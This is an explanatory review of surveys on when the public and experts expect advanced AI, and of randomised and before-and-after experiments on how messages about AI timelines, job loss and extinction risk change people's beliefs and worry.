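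The difference in milestones probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own work by 2030, and it would be surprising if those people also thought AI would need another twenty years to do the work of the remaining professions. Finding out would require asking both groups the same question.

### Why the answers are so far apart

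| Who answered | When | What they had to imagine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,099 US adults (Anthis and colleagues) | May–July 2023 | The first AGI, with no definition | Median of 2 years, leaving out "never" |
| 1,026 Swedish adults (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | June–October 2024 | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as people | 72% never, 13% within ten years |
| 2,000 US adults (Bryson Gillette) | September–October 2025 | Expert-level AI, with a list of examples | Very few never, 75% expect it in the end |
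| Experts and superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it comes this century | Medians of 2050 and 2047 |
| 10,980 US adults (Sacher and colleagues) | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% by 2030 |
| 1,334 Anthropic staff (Sacher and colleagues) | August 2026 | The same | 91% by 2030 |

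No two of these surveys used the same milestone. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Fors Connolly and colleagues cite to explain their own results, shows most clearly how much that matters. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. The Swedish respondents were asked a question much like the one about occupations, which may be one reason so many of them answered "never".

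Asking about an easier milestone has the opposite effect. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national poll from May 2026, asked Americans when AI would heavily influence their daily routine. Eighteen per cent said it already did, 45 per cent expected it to within five years, and 16 per cent said it never would. Respondents who gave either of the first two answers could still think AGI is impossible.

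Answers also depend on whether researchers ask for a yes or no, a year, or a probability. Ruth would have told the Swedish researchers that superintelligence will come, but in more than 20 years. Her brother thinks it is less likely than not to come, so they would have recorded him as a "never", even though he gives it a better chance than she does of arriving by 2040.

The 39 per cent in Anthropic's survey is a share of people, not a probability. If everyone in a country thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a Nobel-level machine by 2030, a survey asking whether they expected one by then would find that 0 per cent did. A survey asking them for the chance would find an average of 30 per cent.

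People give different probabilities depending on how they are asked to write the number. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when asked for a percentage. When the institute asked for odds in the form "one in X", the median was about 750,000 times smaller. Although the question was about extinction rather than dates, the gap is a good reason to distrust any single figure the public gives for something it has rarely thought about.

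Surveys of AI researchers ask each person for three year-probability pairs. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine thousands of curves into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement, so two analysts could draw different timelines from the same answers.

### What to do with "never"

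Suppose 100 people answer the AIMS question about AGI. Twenty say two years, fifteen say five years, ten say twenty years and fifteen say fifty years. The other forty say never. A researcher could honestly report any of these results:

| How the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the 60 people who gave a number | 5 years |
| Mean of the same 60 people | About 18 years |
| Median of all 100 people | 50 years |
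| Share expecting AGI within ten years, among the 60 | 58% |
| Share expecting AGI within ten years, among all 100 | 35% |

The median is the middle answer when people are ordered from the soonest date to the latest. Among the 60, it falls between the 30th and 31st people, who both said five years. Adding the forty doubters at the late end raises the headline figure to fifty years, the answer given by both the 50th and 51st people, even though nobody has changed their mind.

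The mean is worse because it can't be calculated if anyone answers "never", which isn't a number. Even among the 60, it depends heavily on a few extreme answers. If one of the people who said fifty years had said 5,000, the mean would jump from about 18 years to about 100, while the median would stay at five. That is why researchers usually report medians.

More generally, if a share *n* of people say AGI will never arrive, the median for everybody is the date by which a fraction 0.5/(1 − *n*) of the others expect it. When *n* is 0.4, that fraction is five-sixths, so the median falls among the people who said fifty years. If more than half say never, the median answer is "never".

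The Swedish survey shows how much the treatment of "never" answers matters. If all respondents are counted, the median answer is that AGI will never come. If the "never" answers are dropped, as in the AIMS analysis, the median is 11 to 15 years, and 46 per cent of the remaining respondents expect AGI within ten years. "Most Swedes think AGI is impossible" and "Swedes expect AGI in a little over a decade" would therefore both be fair summaries of the same data. The AIMS median is only two years, so the treatment of "never" doesn't explain the whole difference between the two countries.

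The forecasters' medians of 2050 and 2047 also leave out doubt about whether the milestone will come this century, because the institute told people to assume that it would. An expert who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will, and whose median is 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40 per cent chance of coming by 2050, so her median without that assumption is later.

The share of people who say AI will never be sentient depends on which other answers a survey offers. In the main AIMS survey of spring 2023, with 1,169 people, Anthis and colleagues asked how many years it would be until AI was sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. Ten per cent answered "never", and the rest gave a number of years or said "already". When the team asked instead whether AI could ever be sentient, and allowed "not sure", 38 per cent said yes, 38 per cent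 weren't sure and 24 per cent said it never could.

Anthis and colleagues warn against comparing the two questions directly, partly because the one about years had no "not sure" option. That is also a good reason to be wary of the dates, since many people who had no idea whether something was possible seem to have entered a year because the form required one.

### Who expects it sooner

People who use AI expect more of it. In Anthropic's survey, 56 per cent of adults who regularly used AI at work thought it would manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28 per cent of those who had never tried it. Among the staff it was 96 per cent. *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*, in The New Indian Express, reported on a separate survey of about 9,700 users of Anthropic's Claude. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their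 work within a year, and those who handed more over to Claude also expected a bigger change.

Ordinary workers expected AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75 per cent. Using AI and working in a technical job explain only about a quarter of that gap. US workers in computing, engineering and science expected 33 per cent, and those among them who regularly used AI expected 40 per cent.

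Education is more weakly linked to people's expectations, and mostly to whether they expect advanced AI rather than when. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 80 per cent of college graduates thought someone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 72 per cent of other people. The Swedish researchers found that better-educated people were more optimistic about AI, but neither education nor gender was significantly linked to the dates people gave.

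The link between knowledge of AI and expectations depends on how knowledge is measured. Bryson Gillette gave people a quiz on what AI can already do, and 77 per cent of the high scorers expected someone to develop superhuman AI, compared with 54 per cent of the low scorers. But among people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, only 59 per cent expected it, a smaller share than among those who claimed a basic understanding. In Sweden, too, people who rated their own knowledge highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence. The quiz mostly tests whether people recognise what AI can do, so it favours those already inclined to think highly of AI.

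Older people were, if anything, more inclined to expect advanced AI. Among Swedes who gave a date for superintelligence, older respondents tended to choose an earlier one, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). In the American poll, 79 per cent of people aged 55 and over thought someone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 72 per cent of younger adults. Among Claude users, though, people in their first year of a career thought AI could already do about ten percentage points more of their tasks than those with at least 15 years' experience did.

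### What a single survey can't show

Using AI may make people expect more of it, in which case a campaign might achieve more with free trials than with lectures. But people who already expect great things of AI are more likely to try it. A person's job could also affect both use and expectations, since plumbers have less use for a chatbot than programmers do and less reason to think one will replace them. Workers in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work.

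The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public also has several possible explanations. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have different experience of what AI can do, because staff have bigger budgets for using it and often try models before release. TecnoAndroid objects that if privileged access were the reason, staff should also rate today's AI more highly than the public does, and on the hard tasks they don't. The objection is good but not decisive, because staff who have watched the development of several generations of Claude may have learned how fast it improves rather than how good it is now. Staff may also have believed in rapid progress before they applied, since people who think AGI is a century away seldom join a company that is trying to build it. Financial incentives could have influenced their expectations too. The survey was taken only once, in August, and its results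 fit all of these explanations equally well.

Small studies also give imprecise estimates. A 2025 study of 159 people linked fear of the singularity to attitudes to AI. In a sample that size, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.44. Even a precise figure wouldn't show whether fear of the singularity leads people to dislike AI, or whether people who already dislike AI are more easily frightened by talk of a singularity. The link also doesn't show when people expect advanced AI to arrive.

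To test whether using AI makes people expect advanced AI sooner, a researcher could survey the same people before and after they start using it. This would account for people who were already enthusiastic about AI, but not for the effect of other news during the same period. Giving AI tools to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with people who did not receive the tools would account for both.

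## Randomised experiments on messages about AI's timing and dangers

Researchers can test a message's effect by randomly choosing who reads a forecast, giving everyone else a different forecast or none, and then asking all of them the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in occupation, enthusiasm for AI and tendency to worry, so a clear difference in their answers can be attributed to what they read. Two political scientists have run such an experiment with texts that gave different years for the arrival of advanced AI.

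### Three dates for AI that replaces workers

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups were told that, in experts' view, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Depending on their group, they read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group got no timeline.

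All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and rated their confidence in these estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

People who had read about the rapid progress of generative AI thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but UC Merced reported no meaningful change in when they expected job losses. Someone who believed the text with the earliest date would have answered 2026, then less than three years away. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation risks "stubborn".

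A small shift could also be a sensible response to a short text that cites unnamed experts. Suppose a teacher expects AI to take her job in 2050 and reads that experts expect it in 2026. If she gives their date a tenth of the weight in her new estimate, her date moves by 2.4 years, to about 2048. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of that size, even if everyone who read the text responded as she did. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 years, which is plausible for dates that might run from next year to next century, a comparison of two groups of 610, a quarter of the sample each, would detect the shift only slightly more than half the time.

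The doubters were also right about 2026, as the year is nearly over and most teachers and nurses still have their jobs. But AI agents have improved so much since March 2024 that a text naming 2030 might persuade more people today than it did then.

### Two accounts of what happened to worry

Published descriptions of the experiment seem to disagree about its effect on worry. Menon and Zhang write in the abstract, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, but that the three texts pooled together did increase concern about technological unemployment. According to the university's longer account, shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", and only the 2060 text significantly raised worry.

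These statements are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Comparing a group with the control group measures the effect of the whole text, including the experts and the list of threatened professions. Only comparing the 2026, 2030 and 2060 groups with each other isolates the effect of the year. Pooling the three groups makes a small effect easier to detect because it uses more people. The invented figures below show how both accounts could be entirely true.

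| Group | Rise in worry over the control group (standard deviations) | Rise needed for statistical significance | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told 2026 | 0.08 | 0.11 | No |
| Told 2030 | 0.09 | 0.11 | No |
| Told 2060 | 0.15 | 0.11 | Yes |
| All three pooled | 0.11 | 0.09 | Yes |

The third column is calculated from the group sizes. The smallest significant difference between two groups of 610 is 1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610), or 0.11 standard deviations. Between the control group and the other 1,830 people, it is 1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/1,830), or 0.09.

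In this example, all three texts made people slightly more anxious, but only the effect of the 2060 text and the pooled effect were significant. The gap between the 2060 and 2026 groups is 0.07, well short of the 0.11 needed for significance, so the experiment does not establish that either date frightens people more than the other. That fits the university's remark that people who heard AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard it was distant. Most likely, hearing experts predict mass job loss worried people a little, whatever the year.

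The headline "People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI" overstates the experiment's result. The experiment measured how much a text changed people's worry, and people who were already worried would show little change. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

### Was 2060 more believable?

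Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This seems reasonable, since a reader who finds a 2026 date absurd might dismiss the whole text, including the part about nurses and legal clerks.

But they acknowledge that they did not test the credibility of expert forecasts. The result is also odd, because a 45-year-old who read the text in 2024 would be 81 in 2060 and had little reason to fear for her own job. She might have worried about her children's jobs, or about the country. Or the 2060 group might have scored slightly higher by chance, which is a real possibility when researchers compare three texts on several questions and the differences are small.

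A researcher could test the credibility explanation by asking people how believable they found the forecast. The explanation would be more plausible if the 2026 group found their forecast much less believable than the 2060 group found theirs, and if those who believed the 2026 forecast worried as much as those who believed the 2060 one. This still wouldn't prove it, since people who believe a frightening forecast may be more anxious to begin with.

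### What the null result on policy rules out

The three texts did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, whether analysed separately by date or pooled. How useful this result is to campaigners depends on how large an effect they were hoping for.

With groups of 610, Menon and Zhang's experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, or about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. For the pooled texts, it had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. Ashkinaze and colleagues found an effect of 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security, which Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected, and one of 0.16 for science funding, which is about the smallest they could expect to detect.

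The result makes it very unlikely that naming a near date transforms opinion on policy, but a shift of two or three percentage points remains possible. Three points would be about eight million US adults, which a campaigner might consider well worth changing a number in a leaflet. The experiment also tested only a single reading of one text, so it can't show what happens when someone hears "2030" every week for a year from people she trusts.

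Zhang's earlier work had similar results. *Trend across time*, a survey chapter on attitudes to automation from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an experiment that varied the time frame in a question about automation and jobs. The experiment found that Americans did not expect labour market disruption to increase with time. In 2022 Zhang published *No Rage Against the Machines*, which concluded that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. Three similar results are stronger evidence than one, though all come from work by the same researcher. Menon and Zhang place their result in a larger literature in which feeling closer to a risk doesn't necessarily make people support policies against it.

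Information can change people's minds about automation in some settings. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI, gave tax firms information about how far AI could automate particular occupations and asked for their estimates before and after. Firms that received no information kept roughly the same estimates. Firms that learned about tax advisers and auditors raised their estimates for tax clerks and certified tax assistants as well, although they had received no information about those jobs.

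Several things could explain the contrast with Menon and Zhang. An employer who knows what a tax clerk does can work out what the information implies, and has a business reason to care. The information was about how much of a job AI could do, whereas Menon and Zhang's texts made a claim about timing, which is harder to check. Asking the same people twice also makes a small change much easier to detect. But the tax firms estimated automation rates, so their answers don't show whether they expected automation any sooner.

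### Headlines about extinction

Many of the best-known messages about advanced AI warn of human extinction and give no date. Critics argue that these messages do damage even if people believe them, because they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography (the distraction claim). In 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued along these lines in *Scientific American*, as did *Nature* in an editorial.

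Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether narratives about AI's existential risks distract people from its immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

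Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five news headlines, each with its opening text, about catastrophic risks from AI. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in quality or sensationalism. This makes the comparison fairer, but the texts were probably tamer than what a worried person would find online.

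The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving up one step. On a ten-point scale in June, they raised ratings by 0.31, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false findings on average even if the headlines had no effect.

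If the headlines distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen among those who read about extinction. This is how those ratings differed from the control group's:

| Rating of AI's present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
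| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, but only the +0.18 from February stayed significant after the adjustment. So if anything, the extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of ordinary harm.

The 0.42-point drop in May is the best evidence for distraction. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might well find a biased hiring program less serious. After the adjustment, the result fell just short of significance, with a *p*-value of 0.051, which is not very different from 0.049. The June experiment is evidence against distraction. It was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a June result somewhere between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as big as the one in May is unlikely.

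People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. But they gave the two similar ratings for impact, meaning how significant each would be if it happened. This is probably because people give a high score to anything that sounds bad, and a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate a catastrophe higher. It is unlikely that they think a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as biased software, so the impact ratings are weak evidence in either direction.

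The rise in perceived capability also bears on terror management theory, discussed earlier, which suggests that reminders of death make people reject the message. If that had happened here, the people who read about extinction should have rated a catastrophe as less plausible than the control group did, but they rated it as more plausible. This result gives no evidence of a defensive reaction. However, they answered minutes after reading, in a survey that paid them to read, and may have shut the thought out by the following week.

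Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely outcomes were "within the next ten years" rather than when people expected them, so their question mixes up whether people expect something with how soon they expect it. If an article made Ruth certain that superintelligence would arrive one day but didn't change her timing, her 4.5 per cent chance for 2040 would rise to 5 per cent. If the article instead doubled the share of her expectations that fall before 2040, the figure would rise to 9 per cent. A higher ten-year rating could come from either change, though the arithmetic suggests that for people like Ruth a large rise would have to come from timing.

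The regressions described in the article cover how capable people think AI is of causing catastrophes, but they cover perceived likelihood only for present harms. The article focuses on the distraction claim and leaves out Hoes and Gilardi's results on whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development.

### Distraction outside a survey

Someone could accept all of this and still believe the distraction claim, because it is partly about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against a simple version of distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding,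 expertise and regulators' attention. The review also describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds the claim largely unsupported on this larger scale, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This is some evidence against the claim, but weaker than it seems, because interest in all AI topics has grown since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Attention to bias could have risen by half and still have risen less than it would have without extinction warnings. Only a comparison with a world without those warnings would settle the matter, and researchers cannot randomly assign which parliaments see them.

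Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. This removes one objection to talking about extinction in public campaigns about superintelligence, but it has no bearing on whether doing so will change when people expect superintelligence to arrive.

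### Which messages people pick

Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Over two days in October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Messages about jobs were the most effective, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk were the least effective.

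The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions that each showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Everyone therefore saw each message three or four times. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often, and above zero if they mostly pick it as most compelling.

Forcing people to choose between messages has advantages over asking them to rate each one, since many people give everything a high rating. The random selection of messages also meant that no theme gained from always appearing beside weak rivals. But everyone saw messages from across the themes, and there was no control group, so the scores only rank the messages against each other. They can't show whether any message changed a belief or led to a signature, because one of the 18 would have come top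 even if none had any effect.

Each theme's score also rests on only three messages. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. An awkward sentence about extinction could have lowered the existential risk score in the same way, but that theme did poorly among people of most ages and backgrounds, which a single bad sentence wouldn't so easily explain. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", a slight exaggeration, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

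Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though such weapons could kill millions, so the public doesn't seem to turn away from a message just because it describes a catastrophe. People may find it easier to imagine a terrorist using a chatbot to make a virus than a machine taking over by itself. The Seismic team thinks current worries about global security raised the messages' score.

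The team published this as experimental validation of a strategy it already advocated, in a paper that openly calls for mobilising the public. It may therefore have been inclined to favour this result. But the team also takes extinction seriously and says that early warnings of mortal danger moved its own members to act, so it probably did not want to find that such warnings fail to move others.

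Messages about jobs pose a bigger difficulty. The team's own focus groups found that people care a great deal about work but rarely connect the risk to their own job with political action, because they often see retraining as their own responsibility. When Menon and Zhang told people that AI was about to take jobs, support for retraining money, a basic income and limits on automation did not change. People may rate a message about jobs as more compelling than others because they already agree with it, but that agreement also leaves it little room to change their views.

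Still, the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Menon and Zhang's texts were forecasts that didn't ask readers to do anything, while the Seismic messages were compared on how well they prompted action. A proper test would randomly assign people to see a jobs message, an extinction message or no message, then count how many in each group sign a real petition.

### How far a conversation can move people

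A paragraph or five headlines had small effects, but other forms of message may persuade people more. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, describes political experiments in which people talked to a chatbot programmed to persuade them. Supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points. The chatbots persuaded people mostly by being polite and offering evidence, and were far less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

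Choosing a candidate is not much like guessing when superintelligence will arrive, so these results are only a rough guide to what is possible. They do suggest that Menon and Zhang's short text was a weak intervention. Readers who thought 2026 was ridiculous could not ask why the experts believed it, whereas someone talking to a chatbot or a well-informed friend can raise the objection and get an answer.

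People's expectations of when AI will match them at everything may be easier to change than their votes, because most people have thought about how they will vote and few have thought about AI's timing. The surveys on extinction showed that answers to such unfamiliar questions can change enormously with the wording. But Menon and Zhang asked people about their own jobs, which they usually know well. A nurse may hold a firm opinion about when a machine could replace her and hardly any opinion about superintelligence. If so, their experiment would underestimate how far a forecast of superintelligence could change her expectations.

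Persuasion also fades. About half the effect of the political chatbots remained after a month in Britain, and about a third in the United States. Free Malaysia Today quotes David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of the research, as saying that effects lasting that long are comparatively rare in social science. If shifts in forecasts faded at the same rate, a conversation that moved Ruth's date from 2090 to 2078 would leave it between 2084 and 2086 a month later. The experiments on AI headlines and timelines had no such follow-up.

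### Asking for the date twice

Menon and Zhang asked for dates only once, after people had read the texts. Two people's estimates might differ by thirty years before they read anything, and this variation makes small effects of the texts hard to detect. Asking for dates beforehand as well, as *Beliefs about Bots* did with automation rates, removes much of this variation from the comparison.

Asking people the same question before and after a message reduces the number of people an experiment needs, by an amount that depends on how closely their second answers follow their first. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, the first answer accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in the second, and the experiment needs only 36 per cent as many people. A four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would then require about 565 people in each group, compared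 with about 1,570 if the question were asked only once. Menon and Zhang had about 610 per group, so they could have detected considerably smaller effects with the same sample by asking twice.

Asking people for their forecast before they see the message can bias their second answer. Someone who has just typed "2060" may stick to it to avoid looking gullible, or may change it because they guess that the researcher hopes to see a different number. Putting the first question in a separate survey a week or two earlier would reduce both problems, but some participants would drop out in between.

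People who answer "never" give no year to subtract, so a researcher needs another way to measure change in their views. One option is to ask everyone for the chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, 2040 and 2060. A firm doubter could then answer zero each time, and a later shift to 5 per cent would still be measurable. The answers would also distinguish people who expect superintelligence late, like Ruth, from people who doubt it will arrive at all, like her brother.

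## Before-and-after studies of articles, videos and talks

In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people twice, usually without a control group. Most of the studies on AI come from people who want the public to take its dangers more seriously and are looking for warnings that work.

### Seventeen articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit founded in the Netherlands in 2021, tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. It split them into ten groups of 50 and gave each group one article or video (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). The videos were a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking. The seven articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox, the *Washington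 Post* and the Dutch newspapers *AD* and *Trouw*.

Before and afterwards, people listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years and estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause it. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Overall, 40 per cent of people added AI to their list or moved it higher, ranging from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item they were shown.

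The Observatory treats both changes as a rise in awareness, but the percentage measures perceived likelihood. The list comes closer to measuring awareness, but AI is an obvious answer for someone who has just read about it wiping out humanity and is then asked what might do so. Even so, surprisingly few people named it. Only about 7 per cent of the Americans had named AI beforehand, so probably more than half of all participants still left it out minutes after the warning.

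Videos raised the estimated chance by 4.8 points more than articles did. But there were only three videos, so the gap could come from the people in them, and three of the seven articles were Dutch, so it could also reflect differences between countries. The CNN clip did especially well. In a comment under Otto's summary, Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation might explain it. Jakub Kraus replied that CNBC's article was also mostly about Hawking and had no unusual effect, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks very well.

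The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question asking participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction from AI (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
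| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video, the White House on AI concerns | 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, an AI "godfather" on extinction | 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News. Fox's two items did worst on the list of extinction events, at around 30 per cent against 52 per cent for *The Economist*. With 50 people per item, luck alone would typically put about 19 points between the best and worst of seven equally effective items, so a 22-point gap is weak evidence. It looks less like luck because both Fox items came last. But the Fox video raised the estimated chance of extinction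 as much as *The Economist* did, which doesn't fit the Observatory's explanation. The items also differed in message, from a clip of the White House responding to concerns to an expert asking for a halt.

Barten founded the Observatory, and his article was one of the two that raised the estimate by the smallest amounts, so the Observatory at least didn't hide an unflattering result.

People's estimates of how likely the danger was and their worry about it didn't always change together. The Fox video raised the estimates by about 8 points but raised worry less than any other item did.

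Support for action rose too. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, the share of people who wanted laboratories to pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24 to 39 per cent. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't act rose from 22 to 35 per cent. People also said they were more likely to vote in a referendum on a pause, but this is weak evidence of support because opponents can be just as keen to vote.

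We can't infer from these studies how the whole public would react. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first study, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The same articles would also have fewer people left to inform now, because by August 2026, 34 per cent of participants named AI without reading anything first, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

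### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people went to an evening lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares argued for the claim in the book's title for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

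Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what the audience thought. The speaker therefore co-wrote the study that measured how well his own talk worked. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

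Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average went from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
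| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all before that evening, and moved up.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the objections Kestin raised, for instance that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values more easily. It's also possible that the experts had already heard these arguments. But ten people is a very small sample. If experts were as persuadable as the group below them, of whom 22 per cent moved up, there would still be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten would move up.

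The table has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. The survey asked people only after the event how much they had heard about the subject beforehand. A woman who arrived thinking she knew the arguments fairly well, and then found them new and alarming, might report having heard only "a little". Such revised answers could explain some of the link between being new to the subject and being persuaded.

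### What else could explain the rise

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall change. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, 29 or more of the 35 would have raised them only about once in 17,000 tries. News is also a poor explanation, because the two surveys were only about an hour apart. Several more mundane explanations remain possible.

The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with that title, so they weren't typical. Before Soares spoke, they put the risk at 50.5 per cent on average, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent. And 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for the rise to 96 per cent to be any larger. An audience like this may be unusually open to the argument, or may already know so much of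 it that the results understate the talk's effect. We can't tell which from one evening.

Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 didn't answer afterwards. They may have left for unrelated reasons or because they thought the talk was nonsense. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise for all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The rise would disappear only if their answers had fallen by about 14 points on average. That seems unlikely, so the missing answers could have made the rise look bigger than it was but probably don't explain all of it.

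People answered in ranges 20 points wide, so someone whose estimate rose from 59 to 61 per cent counts as moving 20 points, while a rise from 41 to 59 counts as no change. The average is a better guide here than the median, which leads the paper's abstract and rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The median is the answer of the 45th person out of 89, so a single person crossing from one range into the next can move it by 20 points.

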